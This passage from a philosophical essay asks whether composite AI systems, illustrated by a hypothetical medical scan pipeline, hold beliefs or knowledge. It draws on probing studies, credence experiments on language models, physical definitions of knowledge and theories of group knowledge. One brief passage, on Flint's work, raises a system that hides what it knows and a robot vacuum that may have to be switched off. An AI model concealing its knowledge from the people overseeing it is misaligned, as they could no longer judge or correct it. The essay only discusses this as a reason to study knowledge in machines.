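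In probing, researchers train a small classifier to read a fact from a network's activity, which works only if the activity contains information about that fact. One team trained a network on the board game Othello and could read from its activity which pieces stood on which squares. This correlation might play no part in the network's processing, so researchers can change the activity and check whether the output changes. When the team changed the activity that corresponded to a black piece into activity that corresponded to a white one, the network's moves changed accordingly.

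As Chalmers describes them, neither causal tracing nor probing measures credences. Causal tracing handles one supposed fact at a time, and training a probe requires knowing which propositions are true. The steering experiment on Gemma 3 comes closer to locating a degree of confidence, but it covers only one kind of decision in one model. There may be little to find in the simplest components of a composite system. Engineers can read the image model's output and the controller's memory directly. If they log both, they will have a complete record of the split between them, but they still will not know which entry represents the system's attitude.

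Chalmers avoids the dispute over machine minds by speaking of generalised attitudes, which do not require a mind. Even a thermostat has them, since it represents the current temperature and has a target temperature as its goal. When a language model's answer depends on how a question is phrased, he compares its state to what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing", where a person lacks a definite belief but may have one relative to a context. The hospital's system is similar, since it is certain of *s* for one purpose and uncertain of it for another.

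Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that our partner in a conversation has "quasi-beliefs", and that this partner is a virtual entity bound to the memory of that conversation, rather than the abstract model or the hardware. In a composite system, the controller may start a new conversation each time it calls the language model. If the entity in each conversation has its own quasi-beliefs, a doubt that arises in one conversation will affect the next only if the controller passes it on.

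## Reading knowledge off behaviour or off physical state

To apply the functional account, we have to look inside a system for a state with the right causes and effects. Interpretationists skip this search and ascribe whatever beliefs best predict the system's behaviour. Another proposal is to look for a physical pattern that amounts to knowledge wherever it occurs, whether in a brain, a computer or a sheet of paper. Neither interpretationism nor this proposal requires us to decide in advance which parts of a system can know anything.

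### The intentional stance

Taking what Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance means treating something as a rational agent with certain beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will do whatever would satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) quote a strong version of interpretationism from Goldstein and Lederman. On this version, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them.

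Everything the medical system does goes through its controller, so only the controller's behaviour matters for interpreting the system. Suppose the controller has recorded *s* as fact after an output of 0.85 and has discarded the number. From then on, the system treats this scan exactly as it would one with an output of 0.99. We predict its behaviour best by supposing that it is certain there is a shadow, and the image model's 0.85 doesn't change this, because it no longer affects anything the system does. Similarly, if both detectors have their findings but the controller has received neither, the system will ask for a follow-up, so we should not say it believes the shadow is harmless.

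This gives us beliefs. To count as knowledge, a belief must also be true and meet any other requirements, such as coming from reliable detectors. Even a belief is hard to infer from a single action, because different combinations of beliefs and desires can produce the same action. The system might ask for a follow-up because it doubts that the shadow is harmless, or because its designers made it avoid even the smallest risk of missing an illness. We can distinguish these explanations by varying what is at stake and seeing how the decisions change.

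### One number behind many answers

Smolin and Wilder did this with language models. They gave a model the description of a case, such as a patient's profile, and asked about something unknown that is either true or false, such as whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. They put the question in 16 different ways. If the model has a degree of belief *z* in the unknown statement, its responses should have certain properties:

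- Once we know *z*, the model's response to one version of the question should not help us predict its response to another.
- A response should contain no information about whether the statement is true beyond what *z* contains.
- The higher *z* is, the more likely the model should be to choose the action that is better if the statement is true.

The last two properties come from work by Yamin and colleagues on agents that approximately maximise expected utility. Some restriction like the last one is essential, since a single number with enough decimal places could encode any behaviour whatever. Smolin and Wilder chose a very simple form for it. The log-odds of a probability *p* are the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and for each decision *j* they assumed that

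log-odds of taking action *j* = αⱼ + βⱼ × log-odds of *z*, where βⱼ is greater than 0.

The model is equally likely to act or not when the log-odds of *z* are −αⱼ/βⱼ, so this value is its threshold for the decision. The larger βⱼ is, the more sharply the model switches at the threshold.

Three of the 16 prompts asked for an estimate, as a number, a range or a verbal rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for a decision, and 12 of these specified the stakes. Some told the model to act if the probability was at least 1/(*r* + 1). Others told it that a missed case was *r* times as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that won *r* points if the statement was true and lost one point if it was false. An agent that maximises its expected score would use the same threshold in all three cases, by the same kind of calculation as for Wang and colleagues' penalty. The values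 of *r* were 2, 4, 9 and 19, so the thresholds ranged from 33.3% down to 5%.

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains. Besides kidney disease, the models had to judge whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment had produced the higher average result. The researchers fitted the formulas on some of the cases. For each new case, they inferred *z* from the three estimates alone and predicted the 13 decisions, then inferred *z* from the decisions alone and predicted the estimates.

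For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60% to 90% of the variance in the responses. Weaker models were much less predictable. Adding a second hidden number or allowing more complicated curves barely changed the predictions.

A harder test was to predict decisions about bets using formulas fitted only to the other two ways of stating the stakes, or to predict decisions in one domain using formulas fitted to the other two. The predictions remained accurate for the best models, explaining roughly 60% to 80% of the variance, but became considerably worse for weak ones. The best models were also good at reporting their *z*. Their numerical estimate alone achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other responses combined.

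Weaker models often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent threshold. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such models may still have degrees of belief, but not as probabilities that they compare with a stated threshold. The strongest models mostly followed the stated stakes. By contrast, the language models that Wang and colleagues tested hardly adjusted to a penalty for wrong answers, but those were different models and had to decide whether to give an answer of their own.

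The results show that ascribing one degree of belief to a capable model predicts well how it will act in one-off decisions about a yes-or-no matter. They don't cover long tasks or beliefs about more complicated matters. Every prompt told the model to reason before it answered, so a strong model could have written down an estimate each time and then applied the stated rule to it. In that case, the test may have detected a procedure the model repeats in every reply, instead of a belief it has all along.

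Much simpler systems would also pass the test. A program that computes a risk score from a patient's age and blood pressure, and compares it with whatever threshold we enter, would fit the formulas perfectly. So would a program whose risk scores were all wrong, because the test checks coherence, not truth. An interpretationist can accept that such a program has a very limited sort of belief, as McCarthy did for thermostats. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that they are evidence of belief.

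They also examined whether a belief belongs to a trained model or to one particular run of it. They had two of the models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, each write five passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability five times after each passage. About half of the variation in a model's answers about a case depended on which passage it had written. A run's earlier responses usually predicted its later ones better than another run's responses did, though the other run's responses were still useful predictors. We should therefore expect two calls to the same language model within one composite system to differ somewhat in their beliefs, even about the same case.

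### Testing a composite system

All nine models were single language models. To run the same test on the medical system, we would have to ask it every question as a doctor would and record only its final output. Many composite systems produce only one kind of output. A system that writes reports may have no way to accept a bet, so we would have to use the decisions it already makes or add an interface for other decisions, which might change the system we wanted to test.

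We would also have to make sure all the responses come from the same state. In the experiment, every prompt contained the whole case, but the medical system may send a question about the scan to one component and a question about the file to another. The controller may also store an answer that changes its next one. We could save the states of all the components at one moment and restart the system from there for each question. Smolin and Wilder did something similar by replaying the same passage of reasoning before each of the 16 prompts.

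What we would find depends on what the controller does with the 0.85:

| Design | Result of the test |
|---|---|
| The controller discards the number and answers every question from its entry | *z* has one value for all recorded shadows, and it is close to 1 if the system reports them as certain |
| The controller states *s* flatly but uses the number to choose scans for a second check | one *z* close to 0.85 predicts both decisions, with different thresholds |
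| The controller passes questions about probability to the image model but bases decisions on its entry | estimates predict decisions, but decisions reveal only whether the estimate was above 0.80 |

Applying the functional account to the second design produced a separate verdict for each purpose. An interpretationist can describe the system more simply, as 85% confident of *s* and willing to state without qualification anything it is more than 80% confident of.

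If the record reader believes an outdated note that the scan is clear, one hidden number may not be enough to predict the system's answers, because they would depend on whether a question went to the image model or to the record reader. A second hidden number hardly improved the predictions for single models, but it might improve them a lot here. That would be evidence that the system has no single degree of belief about the shadow.

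### Doubts about credences in language models

Two earlier philosophical papers give reasons for caution about such ascriptions. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, distinguish two meanings of "credence". Behaviourists treat a credence as a formal construct derived from an agent's choices, while mentalists treat it as a real mental state that helps cause them. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who ascribe credences to language models generally mean the mental state, because they want to train models to report it honestly, not just to output well-calibrated numbers.

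Language models plausibly have credences, but the evidence is inconclusive. A model that can find its way around a simulated environment may have credences about it, or may only have picked up statistical patterns in language. Probes can detect better than chance whether a sentence is true, but they could also succeed if the model had desires whose strength happened to correlate with the truth.

Temperature, which controls how random the generated text is, is one of the settings that Keeling and Street say can distort measurements of a model's confidence. A model gives each possible next piece of text *k* a score *x*ₖ, and the probability of *k* is proportional to *e* to the power *x*ₖ/*T*, where *T* is the temperature. If there are only two possible answers and "yes" scores 2 points more than "no", the probability of "yes" is about 0.88 at a temperature of 1, 0.98 at 0.5 and 0.73 at 2. Keeling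 and Street suggest that we could avoid this distortion by using the temperature from training, usually 1, and sampling from all possible continuations. Even then, they see no clear mechanism by which a model's credence would be reflected in how often it gives an answer.

Smolin and Wilder's method avoids some of these problems. They used a temperature of 1 and treated each response as a noisy sign of *z*, so the randomness in any single response matters less. They also found that stated probabilities predict decisions, which is some reason to take the stated probabilities seriously. Consistent choices are what a behaviourist means by credence, but a mentalist can still ask for evidence of an inner cause.

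In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) recommend looking for that cause directly. They argue that we cannot learn much from a language model's bets, because we cannot pay it and do not know whether it would care about money. They add that a model has few ways to act on the world, though this reason is weaker for today's agents, which plan and use tools. But we can observe and change everything inside a model, which we cannot do with people. They therefore propose looking for an internal representation of truth, a mechanism by which the model marks a sentence as true or false and that mark then affects its output.

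Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for a representation in a model to count as belief-like, each a matter of degree. The representation should be accurate and coherent, it should work uniformly across different subjects, and the model should use it. In the medical system, the image model's 0.85 better meets the accuracy condition and the controller's entry better meets the use condition, much as with Chalmers's principles of information and use. They wrote these conditions for single models, and the conditions do not settle which of these states would be the larger system's belief.

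### Looking for knowledge in matter

Behaviour is an even less reliable guide if a system may be hiding what it knows. This was one of the concerns behind *The accumulation of knowledge* (Flint, 2021), a series of posts that seeks a definition of knowledge in physical terms. Flint imagines a closed shipping container with animals, plants and computers inside. Someone points to a region of it and claims that knowledge is accumulating there. Flint asks how we could test this claim without assuming that the region contains an agent or a computer.

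In *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021), Flint gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that learns more about the people in the house than anyone intended. We might want to switch it off before it acts on this knowledge, and we could not rely on its answers to find out what it knows. Flint considers four definitions of knowledge and rejects all of them.

The simplest account is that knowledge accumulates in a region if the region increasingly resembles its surroundings, as a map comes to resemble a coastline while someone draws it. But a map in a computer's memory looks nothing like a coastline, and the record reader's finding about the scar may be a single bit, which does not resemble a scar.

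The next definition uses mutual information, which is how much knowing the state of one thing reduces our uncertainty about another, measured in bits, or yes-or-no questions. It does not depend on how a region encodes the information. Suppose that the four combinations of *s* and *r* are equally common, and that *h* is true only when both *s* and *r* are true. Then settling *h* takes 0.81 bits on average. The image model's finding and the record reader's finding each provide 0.31 bits about *h*, but a region that contains both provides the full 0.81, which is more than their sum. Like distributed knowledge, mutual information therefore includes what follows only from the findings together, even if nothing in the region ever combines them.

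Mutual information is far too weak a test of knowledge. Light from the Earth leaves tiny traces on a rock in orbit, so the rock comes to carry an enormous amount of information about human affairs, but it seems absurd to say that it knows about them. Mutual information also cannot increase when a system works something out from the data it already has, which is another form of the problem of logical omniscience.

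Flint's third definition excludes the rock by requiring a digital abstraction layer, which is a way of grouping a system's physical states so that we can predict the next group from the present one without knowing the exact state. In a computer, for example, many arrangements of electrons count as a 1, and we can predict what the program will do from the 1s and 0s alone. Knowledge is then the information that these groups carry about the world, and the rock has none because its traces form no such groups.

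This definition still has a problem with a camera that records everything. It implies that a computer that only stores the recordings gains more knowledge than a person who forgets what she saw but has built a useful model from it. Likewise, a hospital archive of unexamined scans would count as knowing more about shadows than the image model, which reduces each scan to one number. So the amount of information isn't what we value in the image model's output.

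### Kidnapping a go-kart

Under the fourth definition, a system accumulates knowledge as its actions become more finely tuned to one particular state of its environment. In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021), Flint describes a computer that searches the sky for a satellite and has enough power to send it only one message. At first, the computer has a fair chance of success wherever the satellite is. As it narrows down the position, it becomes more likely to succeed if its estimate is right and more likely to fail if the estimate is wrong. Knowledge in this sense makes a system less robust, because its actions come to depend on the world being a certain way.

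This suggests a test, which Flint calls kidnapping:

1. Put the system in one environment and let it run for a while.
2. Move it suddenly to a different but similar environment.
3. Compare its performance there with how it would have performed if it had been there from the start.
4. Repeat this with many other environments. The more the move tends to harm its performance, the more knowledge it had accumulated about the first environment.

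Suppose a go-kart uses a camera to plan its turns. If we replace a right turn with a left turn just as the kart enters it, the kart will take the left turn badly because it has already prepared for a right turn. A simpler go-kart drives straight until it hits a wall, corrects its course and continues. The swap makes no difference to it, so it had no knowledge of the turn. If we add sensors and a hard drive to the simpler kart, it may record more information about the track than the first one ever uses, but it still drives in the same way, so the swap still makes no difference. By this test, recording information, as a camera does, is not enough for knowledge.

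We can kidnap the medical system by swapping the patient after both findings have reached the controller. If the new patient has a shadow but no scar, the system will wrongly report a harmless shadow. It would have asked for a follow-up if it had examined this patient from the start. By this test, it had accumulated knowledge about the first patient. If we swap the patient while the findings are still in the detectors, the result depends on whether the controller will ever use them. The test cannot distinguish true beliefs from false ones, since a system that has prepared for the wrong turn is just as committed. It also misses knowledge in a system that checks its surroundings again before every action, because such a system recovers from the swap at once.

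Flint rejects this definition because of a different case, in which a ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coastline but the ship sinks before anyone uses it. No action depended on the map, so by this definition no knowledge accumulated on board. Yet if we had visited the ship, we would have seen the crew drawing the map, and it would be strange to deny that it was knowledge. We can also suppose that the ship was heading into a storm that was certain to destroy it, so the definition can't be defended by saying that the crew might have survived and used the map.

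### Knowledge for whom?

Several readers replied that the question has no answer until we say who will use the knowledge. Chris Leong argued that a collection of particles represents something only within an interpretive frame, or way of reading it. Whether a store contains knowledge then depends on which frames exist around it, and how much a fact matters depends on the goal. Flint agreed that knowledge is relative to a goal, but asked whether there is really no objective difference between an ordinary rock and an alien artefact that any intelligent species could decode.

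Leong suggested measuring such differences by the length of the shortest program that produces a given text. Flint pointed out that a random text would also score highly but would give its reader no power over anything. Another reader, duck_master, was willing to say that the rock has knowledge, and proposed that knowledge is actionable if its representation is simple enough for an agent to use. Flint replied that simplicity cannot be all that matters, because a textbook of Newtonian mechanics is much more useful than a very simple record of the moon's positions carved into wood.

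Charlie Steiner explained the case of the ship by saying that we expect maps to be legible to the agents around them, so we count a map as knowledge before we see anyone use it. If we tried to predict these judgements from the map's atoms alone, we would get odd results in unusual cases. To avoid them, we would also have to model who might read the map, which requires something like the intentional stance. If Steiner is right, the physical approach does not replace interpretation. In a composite system, it would then matter whether another component can read a finding, and in what circumstances.

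John Wentworth's model makes this more exact. In it, an agent chooses an action for every possible world, subject to constraints, whereas we usually think of an agent as choosing an action based on its information. Lack of information is one of these constraints, because an agent that cannot distinguish two worlds must do the same thing in both. For example, a medieval smith who cannot tell two kinds of iron apart has to treat them alike. If someone gives him a note with different symbols for different kinds of iron, he can treat each kind differently.

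The constraint uses the same relation as possible-worlds logic. A controller with no findings must write the same report in all four worlds of the medical example. With *s* alone, it can write different reports for worlds with a shadow and worlds without one, and with *r* as well it can write a different report in each world. The model also shares an idealisation with that logic, since even an encrypted note would remove the smith's constraint.

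The map removes a constraint as soon as the crew can consult it, because they could then steer one way if there is a reef ahead and another way if there is not, even if they never do so. This suggests that, in a sense, the map was knowledge while the ship was afloat, although nobody used it. Once the map is on the seabed, it can no longer affect anyone's choices.

The disagreement about the ship is therefore about whether information only has to be available to count as knowledge, or has to be used. If availability is enough, the chart was knowledge before it sank; otherwise it never was. There is good reason to count what is available to a robot vacuum cleaner when working out what it could do tomorrow, but predicting what it will do today requires knowing what it uses. Whether the medical system knows about the scar depends on the same choice, when the scar is in the record reader's memory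 and the controller could ask for it but does not.

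## Treating the components as a group that knows

We say that a government knew about a risk, or that a company did not know its product was dangerous. The members of such a group, like the components of a composite system, can hold different information and contradict one another. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of when a group like this knows something. They had groups of people in mind, so we should first consider how the accounts apply to people, and then ask whether they can apply to software.

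The philosopher Anthony Quinton held in 1975 that ascribing a mental state to a group is an indirect way of ascribing it to the members. On his view, if we say that the industrial working class is determined to resist a law, we mean that all or most industrial workers are. *Nonreductive Group Knowledge Revisited* (Kallestrup 2022) states the matching view of knowledge, that a group knows that *p* if and only if all or most of its members know that *p*. Philosophers call such accounts summative. Habgood-Coote, in *Group Knowledge, Questions, and the Division of Epistemic Labour*, counts an account as summative even if it requires only one member to know what the group knows. Non-summative accounts allow a group to know something that no member knows.

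A university can know that it faces a deficit when only its senior managers know, so even a summative account can't simply count members. Its defenders usually count only operative members, who have the authority to make decisions for the group. In some groups, one operative member's knowledge is enough.

### When the members know and the group does not

Kallestrup (2025), in *Knowledge-Qua in Groups*, discusses an example from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert. A college's library committee and food committee have the same members, who all know that the student union serves too much starch. Only the food committee has discussed this and agreed on it, so it seems that only the food committee knows it. But we cannot distinguish the committees by counting the members who know, because the count is the same for both.

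In another case, every member of the library committee knows that the library is short of logic textbooks, but they all keep this secret and would deny it if asked. The shortage never comes up at a meeting, and the committee does nothing about it. It would be strange to say that the committee knows about the shortage.

Kallestrup handles both cases with the notion of knowledge in a role, or "knowledge-qua". A person knows something in her role as a member only if it is relevant to the group's work and she is able and willing to use it there. On his revised summative account, a group knows *p* if and only if a significant number of its operative members know *p* in their roles and make this knowledge available to the group. The starch is irrelevant to the library committee's work, and the secretive members are unwilling to share what they know, so the committee lacks knowledge in both cases.

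A role limits how people may use their knowledge, but not what they know. In an example from Kallestrup's earlier paper, an epidemiologist serves on SAGE, a group that advises the British government. She reads in a newspaper that a few super-spreading events drive most infections. She now knows this, but she cannot contribute it to SAGE until she has consulted the study behind the article.

### When the group knows and no member does

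Summative accounts have more trouble with divergence in the other direction, where a group knows something that none of its members knows. In one of Kallestrup's cases, the admissible evidence at a criminal trial proves beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant was driving the van that hit the victim. All the jurors have also heard from a usually reliable source, which is wrong this time, that he was at home. Because of this hearsay, no juror knows that he is guilty. The judge tells the jury to disregard the hearsay, and Kallestrup concludes that the jury as a group does know that he is guilty.

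The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that courts exclude hearsay because the other side cannot cross-examine its source, and that being unable to cross-examine the source does not make hearsay poor evidence. If a rule against using certain evidence could produce knowledge, a group could come to know things by adopting convenient rules. Kallestrup replies that a jury can form judgements only by the rules that make it a jury, and it cannot choose these rules freely because they have to fit the law. The objection still seems strong, since a rule can fit the law without making true verdicts more likely.

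Alexander Bird gives another case, which does not depend on special rules of evidence. A physicist shows that *p*, and a mathematician proves that *p* implies *q*. They have arranged for an assistant to publish a paper once both results arrive, and the paper already contains the final step. They have no other contact with each other or with the assistant, so when the paper appears, neither knows that they have proved *q*. Bird and Kallestrup hold that the team knows *q*. The case works only if the assistant follows the instructions without understanding the paper, because otherwise one member would know *q*.

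Habgood-Coote takes another example from Bird, in which NASA divides the construction of a space shuttle among specialists who each know how to do only one part of the job. It seems right to say that NASA knows how to build a shuttle, although nobody at NASA does. Jenkins and colleagues surveyed 116 people about a similar case, and Habgood-Coote reanalysed the answers. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement was 6.48 with the claim that the group knew how to do it, 3.10 with the claim that any member knew and 1.68 with the claim that each member knew. The survey measures how people use the word "know", and they may use it loosely, but defenders of summative accounts have to explain why so many people would be wrong.

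### Joint commitment and members' evidence

On Gilbert's account, a group believes *p* when its members jointly commit to accepting *p* as the group's view. Each member must openly express that she is ready to do so if the others are, and this must be common knowledge among them. The group can then hold a view that none of its members holds. For example, an appointments committee may settle on one applicant as the best qualified even if every member privately prefers someone else. K. Brad Wray and others have based accounts of group knowledge on the same idea.

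In The Philosophers' Magazine, Lackey argues that making a group's reasons depend on joint acceptance gives groups too much control over their evidence. Suppose everyone at a tobacco company knows that smoking is linked to lung cancer, but because of the cost, they all refuse to accept this as a reason for the company to put warnings on its cigarettes. On the joint acceptance view, the company has no such reason. If the only evidence it accepts is a small study in which no smoker happened to develop cancer, the company may even be justified in believing that smoking is safe. Lackey finds this absurd, because we would blame the company for failing to warn people when it had good reason to.

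Her own account ties a group's justification to its members' beliefs and evidence. As Koscholke (2020), in *Justified Group Belief, Group Knowledge and Being in a Position to Know*, sets it out, a group is justified in believing *p* if and only if it meets two conditions:

- A significant percentage of its operative members are justified in believing *p*, and the grounds for their beliefs are coherent when we put them together.
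- If the members disclosed all their relevant evidence and discussed it rationally, nothing would emerge that left *p* insufficiently probable.

Lackey requires coherence because of a case with 99 prison guards, who know that only Alan, Bart or Chris could be planning an escape. Of the guards, 33 have good reason to believe that only Alan is planning one, another 33 that only Bart is, and the other 33 that only Chris is. All 99 infer that someone is planning an escape, but for each inmate, 66 guards believe that he is not. If the group believes whatever most of its members believe, it believes that one of the three is planning an escape, but also that Alan isn't, that Bart isn't and that Chris isn't. Lackey avoids this by denying that the group is justified in believing that there is a plan, since the guards' grounds conflict. This seems a serious drawback, because a prison governor who received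 all 99 reports would be foolish not to increase security.

Koscholke argues that the requirement about operative members is too strict. In his example, the founder of a lemonade company protects a recipe with a password that has one character for each employee. She tells the first employee the first character. She tells the second employee what the second character is if the first is such-and-such, and so on. No employee has a belief about what the last character is, but their combined information entails it. Koscholke thinks the group knows the password, but a defender of Lackey could say the group is only in a position to know it.

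### Social processes and dynamic systems

In his account of science, Bird asks what plays the same role in a society that knowledge plays in an individual, rather than starting from the members' beliefs. In Habgood-Coote's summary, his answer is that social knowledge is the output of a social process that produces propositions and has ways of filtering out false ones, and whose results are available for action and further inquiry. Peer review is one such filter.

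Bird illustrates this with Dr N, who publishes a discovery in a field that few people follow. Some years later, he and his few readers have all died or forgotten about it. Then Professor O finds the paper through an index and uses it in her own work. Bird holds that science knew of the discovery the whole time. Kallestrup agrees with Lackey that it did not. He accepts that groups can know more than their members, but holds that members' states, reasoning and relations to one another must determine everything a group knows. On Bird's view, if a fire destroyed the only library that held the paper, the social knowledge would disappear without any change in any person.

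Hiller and Randall (2023), in *Pluralism About Group Knowledge*, side with Bird. They point out that researchers have an established practice of consulting indexes. A crowd with access to the same archive but no such practice would only be disposed to form beliefs about the archive's contents.

In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins gave a well-known example of knowledge that depends on both people and equipment. He described how the crew of the USS Palau, a US Navy ship, tracked its position near land. Some sailors sighted landmarks and reported their bearings, and others recorded them and drew them as lines on a chart. The lines crossed at the ship's position.

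On a dynamic-system account, the whole process of sailors, instruments and chart knows where the ship is. It knows this only while it keeps running, because the last position on the chart would soon be out of date without new bearings. The example is less convincing as a case of knowledge that no member has. Any sailor who reads the chart also knows the position, though no sailor could have worked it out alone as fast as the ship required.

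### Knowing parts of an answer

Habgood-Coote thinks that these accounts overlook how groups divide up questions. In one of his examples, some scouts want to find out whether there is litter on a path, so each of them searches one stretch. None of them finds any. Each scout knows the answer for one stretch, and together these answers settle the question about the whole path. Habgood-Coote's Fragmented Knowledge account says that a group knows *p*, as an answer to some question, when it meets four conditions:

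1. Some members know partial answers to the question, or answers to smaller questions on which it depends.
2. These answers together yield *p*.
3. *p* is available for collective action. This means that the group is disposed to act on *p* in relevant tasks, in normal surroundings and when it works as its constitution requires.
4. *p* is available because of what the members know.

Without the third condition, NASA would know where an employee had left her keys whenever she did. A group's knowledge must also be held by the right members. In a string quartet, for example, the violist and the cellist might have learnt their parts of a Mozart quartet, and the first violinist both violin parts, while the second violinist has learnt nothing. Together the members know how to play every part, but they cannot perform the piece, so the quartet does not know how to play it. They could still make a recording,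 with the first violinist playing each violin part in turn. What the quartet knows therefore depends on the task, much as the medical system can be uncertain about *s* for one purpose and not for another.

The account even allows a group to know something that all its members disbelieve. Suppose three people came to a party, and each member of a rowing club has a partial list of who came. Together the lists name all three guests. Every member wrongly believes that exactly four people came. The club can still know who came, because each partial list is correct. But if the members block a report with three names because they think it is incomplete, the list is no longer available for the club to act on, so the club no longer knows who came.

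Hiller and Randall doubt that any one of these accounts covers every group. They hold that a group knows something when its structure is designed to acquire and process the relevant information and is functioning properly. That structure may work through a single operative member in one group and through joint commitments or a dynamic process in another. This pluralism is plausible, and Habgood-Coote likewise offers his conditions as sufficient for group knowledge but not necessary. Pluralism is less helpful when a group fits two accounts that lead to different conclusions about what it knows, because we then have to decide what the group's structure was designed to do.

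### Three models and a conjunction

The prison guards are a special case of a more general problem, which List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars discovered it in courts with several judges. To see how it affects a composite system, suppose that the hospital replaces its two detectors with three models, each of which examines both the scan and the file. They give these verdicts on whether there is a shadow (*s*) and whether there is a scar (*r*):

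| | *s* | *r* | *s* and *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | yes | yes | yes |
| Second model | yes | no | no |
| Third model | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each model is consistent, but a controller that followed the majority on every statement would accept *s*, accept *r* and reject their conjunction. The summative account has a similar problem with knowledge. If *s* and *r* are true and the models know whatever they correctly accept, most of them know *s* and most know *r*, but only one knows both. A group that knows what most of its members know would then know *s* and know *r* but not know their conjunction, which obviously follows.

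List and Pettit prove that the difficulty is not peculiar to majority voting. They assume that every member's judgements are complete, consistent and deductively closed. This means that the member accepts each statement or its negation but never both, and accepts every statement under consideration that follows from what it accepts. Their theorem concerns rules that turn the members' judgements into collective ones and satisfy three conditions:

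- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of judgements that members of this kind could make.
- Anonymity: all members count equally, so the result stays the same if they exchange judgements.
- Systematicity: the collective verdict on a statement depends only on the members' verdicts on that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

The theorem applies to any group of two or more members that judges at least two basic statements, their conjunction and its negation. No rule that meets all three conditions always produces collective judgements that are complete, consistent and deductively closed.

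The example in the table is enough to prove this for three models:

1. Two models accept *s*, two accept *r*, and two accept "not both *s* and *r*". By anonymity and systematicity, the rule must give all three statements the same verdict.
2. If it accepts all three, the collective judgements are inconsistent.
3. If it rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept "*s* and *r*", because it has rejected the negation. Deductive closure then requires it to accept *s*, which it has rejected.

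For a larger odd number of models, we can add pairs in which one model accepts both *s* and *r* and the other accepts neither. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three statements, so the argument still works. An even number of models can split equally over *s*, and the rule would then have to give *s* and its negation the same verdict.

Kenneth Arrow had proved a theorem of this kind about preferences. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2004) compare their result with earlier such results. Their theorem is about yes-or-no judgements, and a system that pools its components' probabilities faces different problems.

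### Ways out of the dilemma

A controller can avoid the theorem's result by giving up one of the conditions. For example, it can take a majority vote on each premise, *s* and *r*, and then draw the conclusion itself. In the example, it accepts "*s* and *r*" although most of the models reject it. This violates systematicity, because the verdict on the conjunction no longer depends on the votes on it.

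If the controller puts the conclusion first, it takes a vote only on "*s* and *r*" and rejects it. It can then leave *s* and *r* undecided, which gives up completeness, or reject one of them despite the majority. Alternatively, the controller can adopt all of one model's judgements. The result is always consistent, but the models no longer count equally, and removing the other two would not change the system's verdicts.

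The choice between premises and conclusion affects which mistakes the system makes. Suppose that each model is right about *s* 80% of the time and right about *r* 80% of the time, and that all these errors are independent. The chances that the system accepts "*s* and *r*", and so reports a harmless shadow, are then:

| The patient has | Premises first | Conclusion first |
|---|---|---|
| a shadow and a scar | 80% | 70% |
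| a shadow but no scar | 9% | 7% |

When the system puts the premises first, it correctly identifies more harmless shadows, but it also classifies a few additional dangerous ones as harmless. A hospital that considers missed illnesses much worse than unnecessary follow-ups may therefore prefer to put the conclusion first.

The premises can even commit a group to a conclusion that every member rejects. In List and Pettit's example, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. They will support the sacrifice only if the danger is serious, the measure would work and the loss is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises, so all three vote against the sacrifice, yet each premise has a majority of two to one. If the group follows its majority views on the premises, it accepts the sacrifice. Its judgement on the sacrifice is then not a summary of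 its members' judgements on it, though it still depends on what they think about the premises.

Christian List has also described a procedure for groups that divide their work, which assigns each premise to a subgroup and then combines the subgroups' verdicts. The original medical system does this with subgroups of one, since the image model alone decides about *s* and the record reader alone decides about *r*. The dilemma cannot arise there, because only one component judges each premise and neither detector judges the conclusion.

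### Which accounts can apply to software

The accounts require very different things of a group's members:

| Account | What each contributing member must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Joint commitment | commit itself openly to a view on condition that others do |
| Lackey's account | have justified beliefs, if it is an operative member |
| Kallestrup's revised summative account | know things and be willing to use them for the group |
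| Fragmented Knowledge | know part of an answer |
| Dynamic system | contribute to a process that reliably keeps track of something |

Joint commitment is the hardest to apply. The image model outputs a number and cannot commit to anything. Language models can exchange messages in which each accepts a proposal if the others do, but on Gilbert's account, members are then answerable to one another for keeping to what they accepted. It is doubtful that a program has taken on such an obligation if it can produce the opposite sentence in its next run. Joint commitment also requires common knowledge, which components may be unable to attain by exchanging messages over an unreliable channel.

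Lackey's account can apply if we grant that software can have justified beliefs. The controller is the obvious operative member of the medical system, so the system can be justified in believing *h* only if the controller is. Her full-disclosure requirement also applies to the variant in which the controller records *s* after an output of 0.85. The disclosed evidence would include that output, so the system would be justified in believing *s* only if a probability of 0.85 is high enough. The controller's threshold of 0.80 does not settle whether it is, because a designer may have set the threshold for convenience.

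The Fragmented Knowledge account fits the original medical system well. When both detectors are reliable, each knows its part of the answer, at least in the possible-worlds sense. Once the controller has combined their findings and is ready to report a harmless shadow, the answer is available for action because of what the detectors know. If the image model does not know *s*, as can happen when it outputs 0.85, the account's first condition fails even if the controller records *s* as a fact.

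A dynamic-system account assumes the least about the components, since it can include charts and compasses, which nobody supposes have beliefs. It suits agents that keep checking a changing situation better than it suits a pipeline that reads one scan and stops. A monitoring system that compares every new scan with the patient's earlier ones might count as tracking a shadow, even if none of its components represents the shadow's whole history.

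### Organs or members?

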